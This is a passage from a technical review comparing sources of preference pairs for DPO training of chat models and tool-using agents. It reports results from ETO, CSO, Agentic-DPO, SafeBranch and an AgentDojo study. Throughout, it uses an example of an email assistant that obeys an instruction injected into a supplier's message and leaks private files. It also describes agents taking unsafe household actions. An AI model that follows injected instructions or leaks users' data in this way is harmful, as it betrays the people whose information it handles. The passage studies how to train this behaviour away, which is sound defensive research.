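None of these experiments isolates the effect of the rejected answers' source, because the chosen and rejected answers always changed source together. A weak model might need other models' answers only as chosen examples, and might learn just as much with its own failures as the rejected examples.

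### Six ways of building the pairs

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared a wider range of data while testing a new training method against DPO and others. They used two chat models, a Llama 8B model and Mistral 7B, and three kinds of pair. The first kind came from the dataset. For the other two, they sampled six answers per prompt from the model and took either the best and worst or a random two, which a reward model then ranked. They tried each kind with and without first fine-tuning the model on the dataset's chosen answers, giving six settings.

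The experiment used answers sampled from the model once, before preference training, so it compares stale pairs with other models' pairs and includes no pairs resampled during training.

The table gives the average reward on test prompts after DPO, multiplied by 1,000. For each setting, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best on separate prompts.

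| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 151.9 | 159.8 | 129.3 | 134.9 |
| Dataset's pairs | 190.3 | 178.3 | 145.2 | 138.1 |
| Own answers, best and worst | 176.1 | 182.0 | 149.1 | 148.4 |
| Own answers, random two | 180.4 | 181.0 | 148.5 | 145.8 |
| SFT, then dataset's pairs | 194.3 | 190.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 |
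| SFT, then own answers, best and worst | 190.4 | 189.1 | 145.2 | 148.0 |
| SFT, then own answers, random two | 190.7 | 188.3 | 143.6 | 145.4 |

The best source changed with the dataset even though each model started from the same point. Magpie-Air contains answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either model, and its pairs worked best once the model had been fine-tuned towards them. The UltraFeedback answers are worse than what the two models already write, so there the models' own answers worked best. A "stage" therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* acknowledges that one model can be in both stages at once, depending on the alternative data and the judge.

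Random pairs gave a higher reward than best-and-worst pairs only for Llama on Magpie-Air, by 4.3 points without the extra fine-tuning and a negligible 0.3 with it. After a correction for length, random pairs also gave a higher reward for Mistral on Magpie-Air. On UltraFeedback, best-and-worst pairs gave higher rewards for both models. Choosing extremes may exaggerate traits the reward model scores highly, including length, which would offset the benefit of a clearer contrast. The error bars come from repeated sampling of one trained model and don't include variation between training runs, so the smallest differences are weak evidence.

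The best source also depends on how far training lets the policy move. With Matrenok and colleagues' method on Magpie-Air, Llama's answers worked better than the dataset's at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.003$, which lets the policy move much further from its starting point, the dataset's answers gave the best results of all.

### From single replies to agents

All of these experiments trained models on single replies. Developers train agents in rounds too, as Li and colleagues and Chen and Yuille did, but the chat results apply to agents only if agents resemble chat models in a few respects.

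For this case to apply to agents, an agent's samples would have to be about as varied as a chat model's. An agent that has learned to imitate an expert may do nearly the same thing every time. If it takes one action in 99% of attempts at a given state, four samples will all contain that action 96% of the time, leaving no alternative to compare it with. Whole trajectories can still look varied because small differences in wording add up over many steps, even if the decision that matters never changes.

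The labels would also have to be reliable, which is easier for agents when software can check the outcome. Matrenok and colleagues had a program run each solution to a coding problem, and DPO on the model's own random pairs raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 30.2%. For the email assistant, a program could check whether any private text left the account. But if a judge read only the summary, the assistant's own leaking trajectories could score above the alternatives on the stage test, and the result would favor more training on them.

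Agents differ from chat models most in that training changes the states they reach. A chat model receives the same prompts in every round, so new samples change only the answers. An agent, for example, may learn to stop forwarding files when a supplier's message contains an injected instruction to do so. It may then start asking the supplier what the instruction meant, and receive a second message with a new injection. No earlier preference pair contains that state, so the case for resampling is stronger for agents than for chat models.

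The same change can remove states that still matter. If the first round teaches the assistant not to open the "Private" folder, later samples will hardly ever show the folder already open, and the assistant will get no more practice at stopping at that point. But a user might later ask it to open the folder for a legitimate reason, just before an injected message arrives. Keeping some old pairs would preserve that practice. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, an even mix of original and new pairs did best. With the length penalty in place, though, the mix scored only 19.0% after the first round, compared with 18.9% for new pairs alone.

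## Agent experiments that compare sources and training rounds

In agent preference training, researchers most often pair an expert's successful trajectory with the agent's own failed one on the same task. Only a few experiments vary the source of the rejected trajectory, but several follow an agent through repeated training rounds.

### Expert successes against the agent's own failures

The standard method is exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), from Song and colleagues. They fine-tune a model on expert trajectories, let it attempt each training task once, and compare the reward of its trajectory with that of the expert's. They drop the pair if the rewards are equal. Otherwise, they label the trajectory with the higher reward as chosen and the other as rejected, so the chosen trajectory nearly always comes from the expert. They then train the model on these pairs with DPO and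 start a new round in which the updated agent attempts the same tasks again.

The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks) each have a second test with variations absent from training. For example, an agent that practised boiling water might have to boil lead.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new variations |
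|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert successes | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT on expert successes and the agent's own | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Using the agent's failures helped more than adding its successes to the fine-tuning data, especially on new variations. But every ETO run used the agent's own failures as the rejected trajectories, so these results can't show whether another model's failures would have worked as well.

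Song and colleagues also tried WebShop without an expert, taking both trajectories in each pair from the agent. Training an untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these pairs lowered its score from 17.9 to 12.5. When they first fine-tuned the model on its own successes, it scored 48.4, and training on the pairs then raised its score to 51.2. As with the chat models, when an agent rarely succeeds, both trajectories in most of its pairs are failures.

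### Scores by training round

ETO improved the agents for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but then their scores declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped. After the second and third rounds, the agent scored below the SFT model it had started from.

Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The training tasks and expert trajectories stay the same in every round, so new attempts change only the rejected trajectories. The agent trains again on the 1,500 to 3,300 expert trajectories it has already learned to prefer, and because the reference model resets, every margin starts from zero. They suspect that the decline was larger on ALFWorld because its reward records only success or failure, so an attempt that nearly finished the task counts the same as one that never started.

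Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, kept the same two sources but looked for the step where the agent went wrong. In their method, IPR, the agent follows the expert's trajectory up to some step and then acts alone. To score its next action, they have the SFT model finish the task five times after that action and average the rewards. They score the expert's action the same way. If the agent's action scores clearly lower and its attempt ends with a lower reward, the rest of the expert's trajectory becomes the chosen side and the rest of the agent's becomes the rejected side. The loss also includes ETO's pairs of whole trajectories and an SFT term on the expert's successes.

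| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| IPR, round 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| IPR, round 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| IPR, round 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| IPR, round 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| IPR, round 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |
| ETO, best round | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |

IPR improved for longer than ETO but eventually declined too, which Xiong and colleagues also attribute to overfitting. Their headline scores use the best round on each benchmark, which inflates the results of any method whose scores fluctuate. By round 5, IPR was about level with ETO's best round. IPR also took three times as long to train.

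A separate group had less success with ETO. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of it on Llama 3 8B. The agent then completed 42.0% of tasks on WebShop and 57.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 46.4% and 61.0% after SFT on the expert's successes alone. After three rounds of fine-tuning on successes, including its own, the agent completed 52.0% and 61.5%.

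The expert, GPT-4, may explain part of this. It completed only 35.6% of the WebShop tasks, so the SFT agent was already better than the model it had learned from. Song and colleagues' starting agent roughly matched GPT-4 on WebShop, with an average reward of 63.1 against 63.2. The two groups also used different base models and training data, so it is hard to say how much this difference matters.

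### Critical step optimization

Li and colleagues designed critical step optimization (CSO) to find the actions that decide whether an agent succeeds. Their agent has 8 billion parameters, and the expert is a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each round has five steps.

1. The current agent attempts the training tasks, and the researchers keep only its failed trajectories.
2. At each state in a failed trajectory, the expert proposes five alternative actions.
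3. Claude, now acting as a judge, scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The state becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. The researchers replace the agent's action with a high-scoring alternative and let the agent itself continue to the end of the task.
5. If the final answer is now correct, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the agent's original action becomes the rejected one.

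Suppose the email assistant reads the supplier's message, lists the private files and forwards them. The expert might propose writing the summary instead of listing the files. If the assistant then finishes the task without sending anything private, the pair compares writing the summary with listing the files, both as next steps after reading the message.

An expert's action can be good but useless to a weaker agent. For example, the expert might start a complicated database search whose results the agent can't interpret. The fourth step removes such actions from the chosen side by letting the agent finish the task.

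The final dataset had only 671 pairs, and about 16% of the steps in the trajectories received supervision. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires general assistants to combine reasoning with tool use. The agent answered 51 correctly, up from 37 after SFT. The researchers' own versions of ETO and IPR reached about 40 and 46. On XBench-DeepSearch, which has 100 research questions, CSO raised the score from 23 to 29, while ETO scored 22 and IPR 24.

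ETO and CSO both pair expert successes with the agent's failures, but their results on GAIA differ by about 11 questions. Which model produced a trajectory may therefore matter less than how much of the trajectory each pair covers and how carefully developers check the pair.

### Three sources at the same steps

Li and colleagues then kept the failed trajectories and critical steps the same and changed only where the chosen and rejected actions came from.

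| Chosen action | Rejected action | GAIA score | Correct answers out of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 35.9% | 37 |
| Agent's success | Agent's failure | 42.7% | 44 |
| Expert's success | Expert's failure | 46.6% | 48 |
| Expert's success | Agent's failure | 49.5% | 51 |

With the agent's failures as the rejected actions, switching the chosen action from the agent's to the expert's added seven correct answers. Switching the rejected action from the expert's to the agent's, with the expert's successes as the chosen actions, added three. The larger gain from changing the chosen action agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding in chat that the chosen side matters more. The gain of three also favours using the agent's own mistakes as the rejected side, but only slightly.

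A three-question difference is weak evidence that one agent is better than another. All the agents answered the same 103 questions, so the comparison depends on the questions that only one of the two got right. In the strongest case, there were three such questions and the same agent got them all right, but three coin tosses would all land the same way 25% of the time. If there were 15 such questions, the split would have been 9 to 6, and 15 coin tosses would come out at least that uneven about 61% of the time. For the seven-question difference, the probability is about 2% in the strongest case and 12% with 15 such questions.

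Li and colleagues based their results on three runs, mainly because web searches return different results at different times. Repeating the runs reduces one source of noise but doesn't enlarge the set of questions. In another of their tests, raising the number of expert alternatives at each step from three to five also added three correct answers, and raising it to seven added no more.

It is also unclear what counts as an "expert failure" in this set-up, because the agent completes the task after each expert action. If expert failures were the alternative actions after which the agent failed, some of them were probably good actions that the agent didn't know how to follow up. Training would then have penalised good actions, and the comparison would make expert failures look worse than they are.

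Even so, the pairs that came entirely from the expert account for 11 of the 14 questions that the best version gained over SFT. This agent could evidently improve a good deal without using its own mistakes as rejected examples. Some of that improvement may have come from the chosen actions alone. Fine-tuning a version on only those actions would have tested this.

The mixed pairs gave the best result, even though DPO could separate them by the two models' writing styles. Such a difference in style misled the chat models that Wang and colleagues trained for safety. Style may matter less when both sides consist of a short action in the same state, or the expert's better actions may have outweighed the effect of style.

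### Why ETO declined and CSO did not

Li and colleagues also ran ETO, IPR and CSO for several rounds, testing them only on the easiest of GAIA's three levels, which has 39 questions. The SFT agent answered 18 correctly. CSO reached 24 by round 2 and IPR reached 22 in round 2, and both scores stayed the same in round 3. ETO improved at first but fell below the SFT agent by round 3. CSO's lead over IPR was two questions, each worth 2.6 percentage points.

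They attribute ETO's decline to its penalizing the correct steps in a failed trajectory along with the mistake. Suppose the email assistant opens the right message, looks up the order, checks the invoice and then pastes a private file into its reply. DPO on the whole trajectory lowers the probability of all four actions. The first three decreases would cancel out if the expert had written exactly the same calls, but an expert usually words its calls differently or takes another route. Repeating this over several rounds could make the assistant worse at finding orders and invoices. The problem might grow as the assistant improves, because its remaining failures would contain more good steps.

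Lan and colleagues found direct evidence that failed trajectories contain useful steps, though the trajectories they studied came from the expert, GPT-4. On difficult shopping tasks, GPT-4 often clicked through to the next page of products when nothing on the first page was suitable, then failed for another reason. Their own agent tended to pick an unsuitable product from the first page. When they started it partway through some of GPT-4's failed attempts, it completed tasks it had never completed from the beginning. Fine-tuning on the useful parts of those attempts raised its success rate on WebShop to 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for fine-tuning on successes with the same number of attempts per task.

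This is also a reason to be careful with another model's failures. If Lan and colleagues had used GPT-4's whole failed trajectories as rejected examples, they would have trained the agent against clicking to the next page, which it needed to learn. An agent's own failures carry less of this risk because the good steps in them are mostly steps it already takes, although training can still make those steps rarer.

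The penalty on good steps could plausibly have caused ETO's decline, but ETO and CSO also differ in other ways. CSO asks the expert for new alternatives in every round, so it refreshes both sides of the pairs, whereas ETO, as Song and colleagues ran it, reuses the same expert trajectories. CSO also trains on far fewer tokens, so it has less opportunity to overfit. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, IPR declined only after three rounds on ALFWorld and after four on the other two benchmarks, so CSO's steady score in round 3 does not show that it would avoid a later decline. A better test would use the same pairs of whole trajectories, compute the loss only on the critical steps, and check whether the decline disappears.

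### What the data cost

Li and colleagues estimate that one round of CSO uses about 168 million tokens on a pool of 123,000 tasks, mostly for scoring steps and finishing the modified attempts. ETO uses about 212 million, because their version samples a new expert trajectory for each task. A method that scores every step but never checks the outcome uses about 141 million.

These totals appear to leave out the agent's own first attempts, which all three methods need. At an average of 1,381 tokens each, 123,000 attempts would add 170 million tokens and reduce CSO's saving over ETO from 21% to about 12%. A developer who already has expert trajectories from the SFT stage, as Song and colleagues did, would not need new ones. Token counts also don't reflect differences in price, since a token from a large commercial model costs much more than one from an 8-billion-parameter agent.

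If one such round produced the 671 pairs, each pair took about 250,000 tokens. The outcome check seems to have been worthwhile, because without it Li and colleagues obtained 4,126 pairs but the agent answered only 45 of the GAIA questions correctly instead of 51. Without the scoring step, they obtained 1,967 pairs and 50 correct answers, so scoring mainly reduced the number of attempts that had to be finished.

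### A second agent that supplies failures

Jung and colleagues trained a failure agent alongside the main agent, starting both from the same SFT model. In each round, the failure agent trains on pairs of failed trajectories from both agents, with the higher-reward failure as the chosen one, so it learns to produce failures that are closer to success. The main agent then trains on expert successes paired with failures from either agent, and on pairs of one failure from each agent. A small SFT term keeps the main agent close to the chosen trajectories.

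The table compares the average rewards with those of ETO, which Jung and colleagues ran themselves on most of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B: ETO | Llama-2-7B: with failure agent | Qwen3-4B: ETO | Qwen3-4B: with failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.0 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 72.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 65.6 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 55.5 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
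| InterCodeSQL | 49.4 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 69.1 |

The improvement appears in every row, though it was only 0.2 points for Llama-2-13B on new ScienceWorld variations. Scores from different papers are harder to compare. Song and colleagues reported 67.4 for ETO with Llama-2-7B on WebShop, which is higher than the result with the failure agent here. But their SFT model also started about four points higher, and ETO's gain over SFT was similar in both papers.

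One control comes close to testing the source of the rejected trajectories. Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with a second ordinary agent, trained on expert successes and its own failures. The main agent then scored 62.8 on WebShop, about the same as with ETO and 3.9 points below the version with the failure agent. The improvement therefore depended on what the added agent had learned to do, not just on adding one.

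The failures in this experiment were off-policy in origin, since a separate model generated them, and they still helped. However, the main agent may well have been likely to make the same errors, because both agents started from the same model and the failure agent also learned from the main agent's failures. The control also doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected trajectories. Some pairs use a failure as the chosen trajectory, so replacing the failure agent changed both the chosen and the rejected trajectories.

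It is also unclear whether harder failures caused the gain. On WebShop, the failure agent's failures were no more likely to be near misses than the ordinary agent's. But it failed in about 60% of its attempts, compared with 49% for the ordinary agent, which gave the main agent more rejected trajectories, and its failures varied more. Either the larger number of failures or their greater variety could explain the WebShop result.

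### One round of the starting model's own trajectories

*OffSeeker* took both the chosen and rejected attempts in its 21,000 pairs from the SFT model and did not refresh them. A language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on all six research benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On the text-only GAIA questions, the score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%, or four more correct answers. Versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters also improved.

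Stale pairs with no expert trajectory on either side can therefore help an agent that already succeeds fairly often, unlike the untuned model that Song and colleagues tested. The gain is somewhat smaller than that of Li and colleagues' agent, which answered seven more questions correctly after training on its own successes and failures. That agent started from a lower score, and its pairs covered single steps with checked outcomes, so comparing the two results gives little evidence about whether refreshing the pairs would have helped *OffSeeker*.

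The main argument for this approach is cost. The developers spent about $350 on web searches for 50 updates of online reinforcement learning, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They put the search cost of offline training at zero, which leaves out the searches needed to generate the pairs. With up to four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs need at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 attempts. If each attempt made 11 searches, roughly the average number of tool calls that a stronger model needed on similar tasks, the searches would cost about $230 at the same price. However, developers pay this only once and can reuse the pairs to train other models.

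### Changing only the rejected trajectories

Very few agent studies hold the chosen trajectories fixed and change only the rejected ones. Many compare a complete method with SFT instead. For example, Chen and Yuille paired expert actions with the agent's own likely mistakes and refreshed those mistakes every round. On simulated customer-service tasks, their 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after SFT and 40.0% after online reinforcement learning. The method improved greatly on SFT at a much lower cost than reinforcement learning, but the comparison with SFT doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting the agent's own mistakes rather than just any mistakes.

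Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, held the chosen trajectories fixed. The experiment used three groups of *AgentDojo* tasks (banking, travel and office work) in which tool results contain injected instructions. A program checked every tool call against a short written security policy, which might, for example, forbid sending money to a recipient the user had not named. Yu first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on its own attempts that completed the task without breaking a rule. DPO then used such attempts as the chosen trajectories and different selections of the model's other attempts as the rejected ones.

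The table shows the results on new user tasks. Before any training, the model broke a rule in 37.2% of attempts, and 12.4% of the attacks succeeded.

| Rejected trajectories | Share that broke a rule | Pairs | Attempts that broke a rule after training | Successful attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | None | None | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Failures that broke no rule | 0% | 73 | 31.9% | 6.5% |
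| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 113 | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Any failures | 55% | 93 | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| Attempts that broke a rule | 100% | 113 | 10.3% | 0.5% |

All the rejected trajectories came from the same model, so this experiment varied the kind of error but not its source. The result still matters for choosing a source, because training the model to reject its own failures did not reduce violations when those failures contained no violations. The violation rate ended slightly higher than after SFT. For example, an email assistant that learns to reject its own clumsy summaries will probably keep pasting private files.

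The number of pairs doesn't explain the pattern. When Yu reduced the last set to 73 pairs, the violation rate was 6.2% in the one run tested. Where the trajectories were cut off explains some of the pattern. Those in the last row stopped right after the forbidden call, while the others stopped at a random point. In a single run, cutting off the rule-breaking trajectories at random points raised the violation rate from 9.2% to 16.9%, which is still below the rates for the other selections.

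The test covered only 23 user tasks, each combined with several attacks. Allowing for that, the difference between rejecting only rule-breaking attempts and rejecting only rule-abiding failures could be from 11 to 45 points. The same program chose the rejected trajectories and measured the violations, so the agent may have learned that program's rules better than it learned the policy behind them. Under *AgentDojo*'s separate scoring of the attacks, the three selections that included violations gave similar results.

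With one more change, Yu's set-up could test whether the source of rejected trajectories matters. Another model or a script would supply the rule-breaking attempts, matched to the agent's own by the rule they broke, while the chosen trajectories and the checking program stayed the same. Li and colleagues' comparison, which found a three-question difference, is the closest agent research has come to this test, but it concerned wrong answers to research questions, not unsafe actions.

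## Whole trajectories or single decisions

Rejecting the agent's own failures may not be enough if the preference pair doesn't isolate the mistake. An email assistant that leaks a file has usually done several useful things in the same attempt. Developers can compare the whole attempt with a safe one, or compare only the leak with a safe action in the same state.

### What each kind of pair compares

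Let $\ell(a \mid s)$ stand for $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, the change in an action's log-probability since training began. A whole-trajectory pair adds up these changes over each trajectory, and the actions that both trajectories share cancel out. If the trajectories first differ at state $s_k$, the DPO margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\ell(a_k^+ \mid s_k) - \ell(a_k^- \mid s_k)\right] + \beta\left[\sum_{t>k} \ell(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \sum_{t>k} \ell(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\right].$$

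The first bracket compares two actions taken in the same state. The second sums the terms for actions taken in states that only one of the trajectories reached. For a same-state pair, only the first bracket applies.

Two separate attempts often diverge for a harmless reason. One might search for the supplier's name while the other opens the newest message. State $s_k$ is then the point where the assistant chose how to find the message. The leak is somewhere in the second bracket, with no safe action from the same state to compare it with.

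DPO can widen the margin through any of these terms. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training brings the margin to 1, which takes a total change of 10 in the log-probabilities. If five actions on each side share that change equally, the leaking action's log-probability falls by 1, and its probability falls to 37% of what it was. With a same-state pair, the log-odds of the safe action against the leak rise by the full 10, so the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. Real training won't split the change equally, but nothing in the loss directs it to the leak.

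The derivation of DPO also becomes less secure. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, point out that the rescaling factor $Z$ depends on the state. It cancels when both actions start from the same state, but two trajectories pass through different states and leave different factors behind. (The exception is the case that Xiong and colleagues identified, in which the history fully determines each tool result.)

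Shi and colleagues changed the loss to correct for trajectory length and to give later actions less weight. They sorted an agent's own failed trajectories into three groups by length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained on each group. With plain DPO, scores in the simulated science laboratory fell rapidly as the rejected trajectories got longer, but they held steady with the new loss. So an agent's own failures can be poor training material simply because they are long. The failures in this study also often contained repeated actions or meaningless text.

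Giving later actions less weight is a crude fix for safety, though. With a discount factor of 0.5 and five steps, the last action counts about half as much as the first, even though the assistant may well leak the file near the end.

### SafeBranch

*SafeBranch* has the clearest safety comparison of the two kinds of pair. The agent, a 32-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, carries out household tasks in a simulator. The benchmark's rules check for hazards before each action and at the end of the task.

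In one task the agent has to clean a dusty electric fan. It wets a paper towel and then proposes to wipe the fan while it is still running. A rule flags the action, and the researchers restore the simulator to the state just before it. GPT-4o, acting as a critic, writes a short hint about turning the fan off first. The agent reads the hint and switches off the fan instead. The researchers then delete the hint, which leaves two actions by the same agent in the same state. If the hazard appears only at the end, as when a tap is left running, the critic also has to work out which step to return to.

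The hint is necessary because an agent that tries again without one will probably repeat its mistake. Rolling back also saves time. The method produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as ordinary repeated sampling in the same period. First a language model and then the researchers removed pairs whose safe action failed to fix the hazard, could not be carried out, or made sense only with the hint. That left 475 pairs from the training tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the agent briefly on the safe actions and then applied DPO.

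The table shows safe success, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a safety rule. The researchers also altered the benchmark's tasks by adding an unrelated object to the scene or changing the object the agent had to handle. All the trained versions used the same amount of data from the same agent's attempts.

| Training | Task success, 32 test tasks | Safe success, 32 test tasks | Safe success, object added | Safe success, target changed |
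|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 (21 tasks) | 0.031 (1 task) | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| SFT on safe actions | 0.594 (19) | 0.219 (7) | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 0.656 (21) | 0.000 (0) | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| DPO on whole trajectories, both completing the task | 0.594 (19) | 0.000 (0) | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| SFT, then DPO on same-state pairs | 0.594 (19) | 0.281 (9) | 0.355 | 0.469 |

DPO on whole trajectories produced no safe success on the test tasks, even though the rejected trajectories were the agent's own unsafe attempts. Requiring both trajectories in a pair to complete the task made no difference, so the problem wasn't that DPO had learned to distinguish success from failure instead of safe from unsafe. In a task that involved putting a peach on a dirty plate, the agent trained on whole trajectories placed the peach without wiping the plate. The SFT agent wiped the plate but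 then placed the peach repeatedly. The agent trained on same-state pairs wiped the plate, placed the peach, closed the fridge and stopped.

Nine safe tasks against none is a large difference even with only 32 tasks, since nine coin tosses would all land the same way only 0.4% of the time. The lead of same-state pairs over SFT is much less certain, at two tasks on the original test, about one with an added object and about five with a changed target. Same-state pairs also did better than SFT on a finer measure, the share of safety conditions that the agent met, which was 0.589 against 0.390 with an added object and 0.795 against 0.689 with a changed target.

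The researchers also used safe success on the same 32 tasks to choose which checkpoint of each agent to report. The same-state agent scored 0.281 after 30 training steps, 0.161 after 50 and 0.034 after 150. Every checkpoint after step 30 scored below the SFT agent's best of 0.219, so choosing a checkpoint on separate tasks could have removed the same-state agent's lead. This selection method doesn't explain the failure of DPO on whole trajectories, which scored zero even though its checkpoint was chosen the same way. The researchers trained each method only once.

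The researchers did not use the altered tasks to choose the checkpoint, but many of these tasks are probably versions of training tasks. The researchers made 147 of them by adding an object, with at most two from each original. The overlap with training might explain why the trained agents scored higher on the altered tasks than on the original test.

The safety gains came with some loss of ordinary competence. Task success fell from the untrained agent's 0.899 to 0.819 with an added object, and from 0.803 to 0.694 with a changed target. The same-state agent failed to finish 13 test tasks and finished another 10 unsafely. In nine of those 10, it left a hazard at the end, so failing to clean up remained its main unsafe error.

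The same-state pairs may have worked partly because their safe actions contained the critic's advice, and not only because the two actions shared a state. The agent had produced the safe trajectories by itself. SFT on the safe actions accounts for six of the eight tasks gained over the untrained agent, which fits Pan and colleagues' view that the chosen side matters most. The brief fine-tuning before DPO explains less, since DPO on the same-state pairs still reached 0.250, or eight tasks, without it. A stricter test would have the agent continue from both actions to the end of the task, then train one version on the two actions and another on the two complete continuations.

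The method also depends on having pairs for each kind of error. On a second household benchmark, the share of hazards handled correctly rose from 0.274 to 0.438. Accuracy on property damage, which had 123 pairs, rose from 0.034 to 0.428. The researchers could not build any pairs for spoiled food, and accuracy there stayed at 0.079.

### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille avoid rollbacks by using existing expert trajectories. In each state, their method, Agentic-DPO, has the current agent propose four actions and pairs the expert's action with the most probable proposal that differs from it. If none of the four is usable, the method skips that state until a later round. It never executes the agent's actions, so it needs neither a working environment nor a reward model.

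The table shows success rates on τ-bench retail, where an agent handles requests from simulated shop customers. Each figure averages three training runs. Format variation means rewriting tool calls in several formats, as Chen and Yuille did.

| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| SFT | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| SFT with format variation | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
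| ETO (whole trajectories) | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

The fairest baseline is SFT with format variation, because Agentic-DPO uses the same variation. Agentic-DPO still beats it by 12 to almost 18 points. ETO also rejects the agent's own failures, but over whole trajectories, and it did worse at every model size. Its results for the 9B model had a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. That fits the idea that whole-trajectory pairs give an unreliable signal, though ETO also lacked the format variation.

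For the 9B model, Agentic-DPO's lead of 1.4 points over online reinforcement learning is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods performed about equally. But a training step of reinforcement learning took about 8.5 times as long as one of Agentic-DPO, which took 1.6 times as long as one of SFT. The training trajectories and test tasks both came from the benchmark's public retail material, so they may overlap.

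Chen and Yuille tested the parts of the method on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, with the 2B model.

| Version | Original tasks | Reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Without SFT beforehand | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the SFT term during DPO | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| Without variation in the format of actions | 88.5% | 75.3% |
| Without mistakes added to the history | 89.2% | 78.5% |
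| SFT with format variation, no DPO | 83.4% | 81.1% |

Without SFT beforehand, the model's tool calls were so badly formed that the benchmark could not grade them. Without the SFT term, which stabilises training, the agent performed worse than it did with no preference training. The benefit of rejecting the agent's own mistakes therefore depended on continued training on the expert's actions.

The number of sampled actions mattered much less. Accuracy rose when Chen and Yuille sampled two to four actions per state instead of one, but levelled off beyond that. Training seems to need only one plausible mistake per state, not an estimate of how often the agent makes each mistake. But none of the ablations took the rejected action from another source.

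Chen and Yuille also varied how many times they resampled the rejected actions. The 2B model improved over several rounds and then declined, while the 4B model improved more slowly without a clear decline. The 9B model reached its best result after one round. They suggest that a larger model's first mistakes are already close to the distinctions it needs to learn. The 9B model also had little room to improve, since it scored 92.2% before DPO and 94.1% with the full method. A harder benchmark might show more benefit from resampling.

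### On-policy actions in an expert's states

Agentic-DPO's main limit is that the agent chooses the rejected actions but not the states in which it takes them. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method can't cover the new states an agent reaches through its own actions over a long task. If an agent has a 10% chance of leaving the expert's route at each step and never rejoins it, only 39% of attempts are still on the route when the agent makes its tenth decision. In the rest, it makes that decision in a state that the training pairs never included, and its errors can compound from there.

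Agentic-DPO can therefore teach the email assistant not to list the private files, but it can't teach the assistant to stop once the list is open. If the expert trajectories contain no injected instructions, it can't teach either lesson.

Chen and Yuille insert a wrong tool call and an unhelpful result into the history before one of the expert's actions. This helps a little, because the agent practises acting after something has gone wrong. Leaving out the inserted mistakes lowered accuracy on reworded tasks by seven points. However, these mistakes are scripted, and an agent's own mistakes may lead to quite different situations.

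*SafeBranch* takes both the state and the rejected action from the agent, as does the critical step method of Li and colleagues. But the unsafe actions in *SafeBranch* came from the untrained agent, and the researchers didn't resample them after fine-tuning, so they were already off-policy when DPO began.

### Finding the decisive step

The usefulness of a same-state pair depends on which state developers choose. When no expert or critic marks the mistake, they can compare a failed attempt with a successful one and look for where the two diverge.

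In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs from single decisions for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They find the first step where a failed attempt departs from a successful one even though the computer is in an equivalent state. The agent's action at that step in the failed attempt becomes the rejected action. The chosen action comes from the successful attempt or, if the two attempts don't line up, from a general model.

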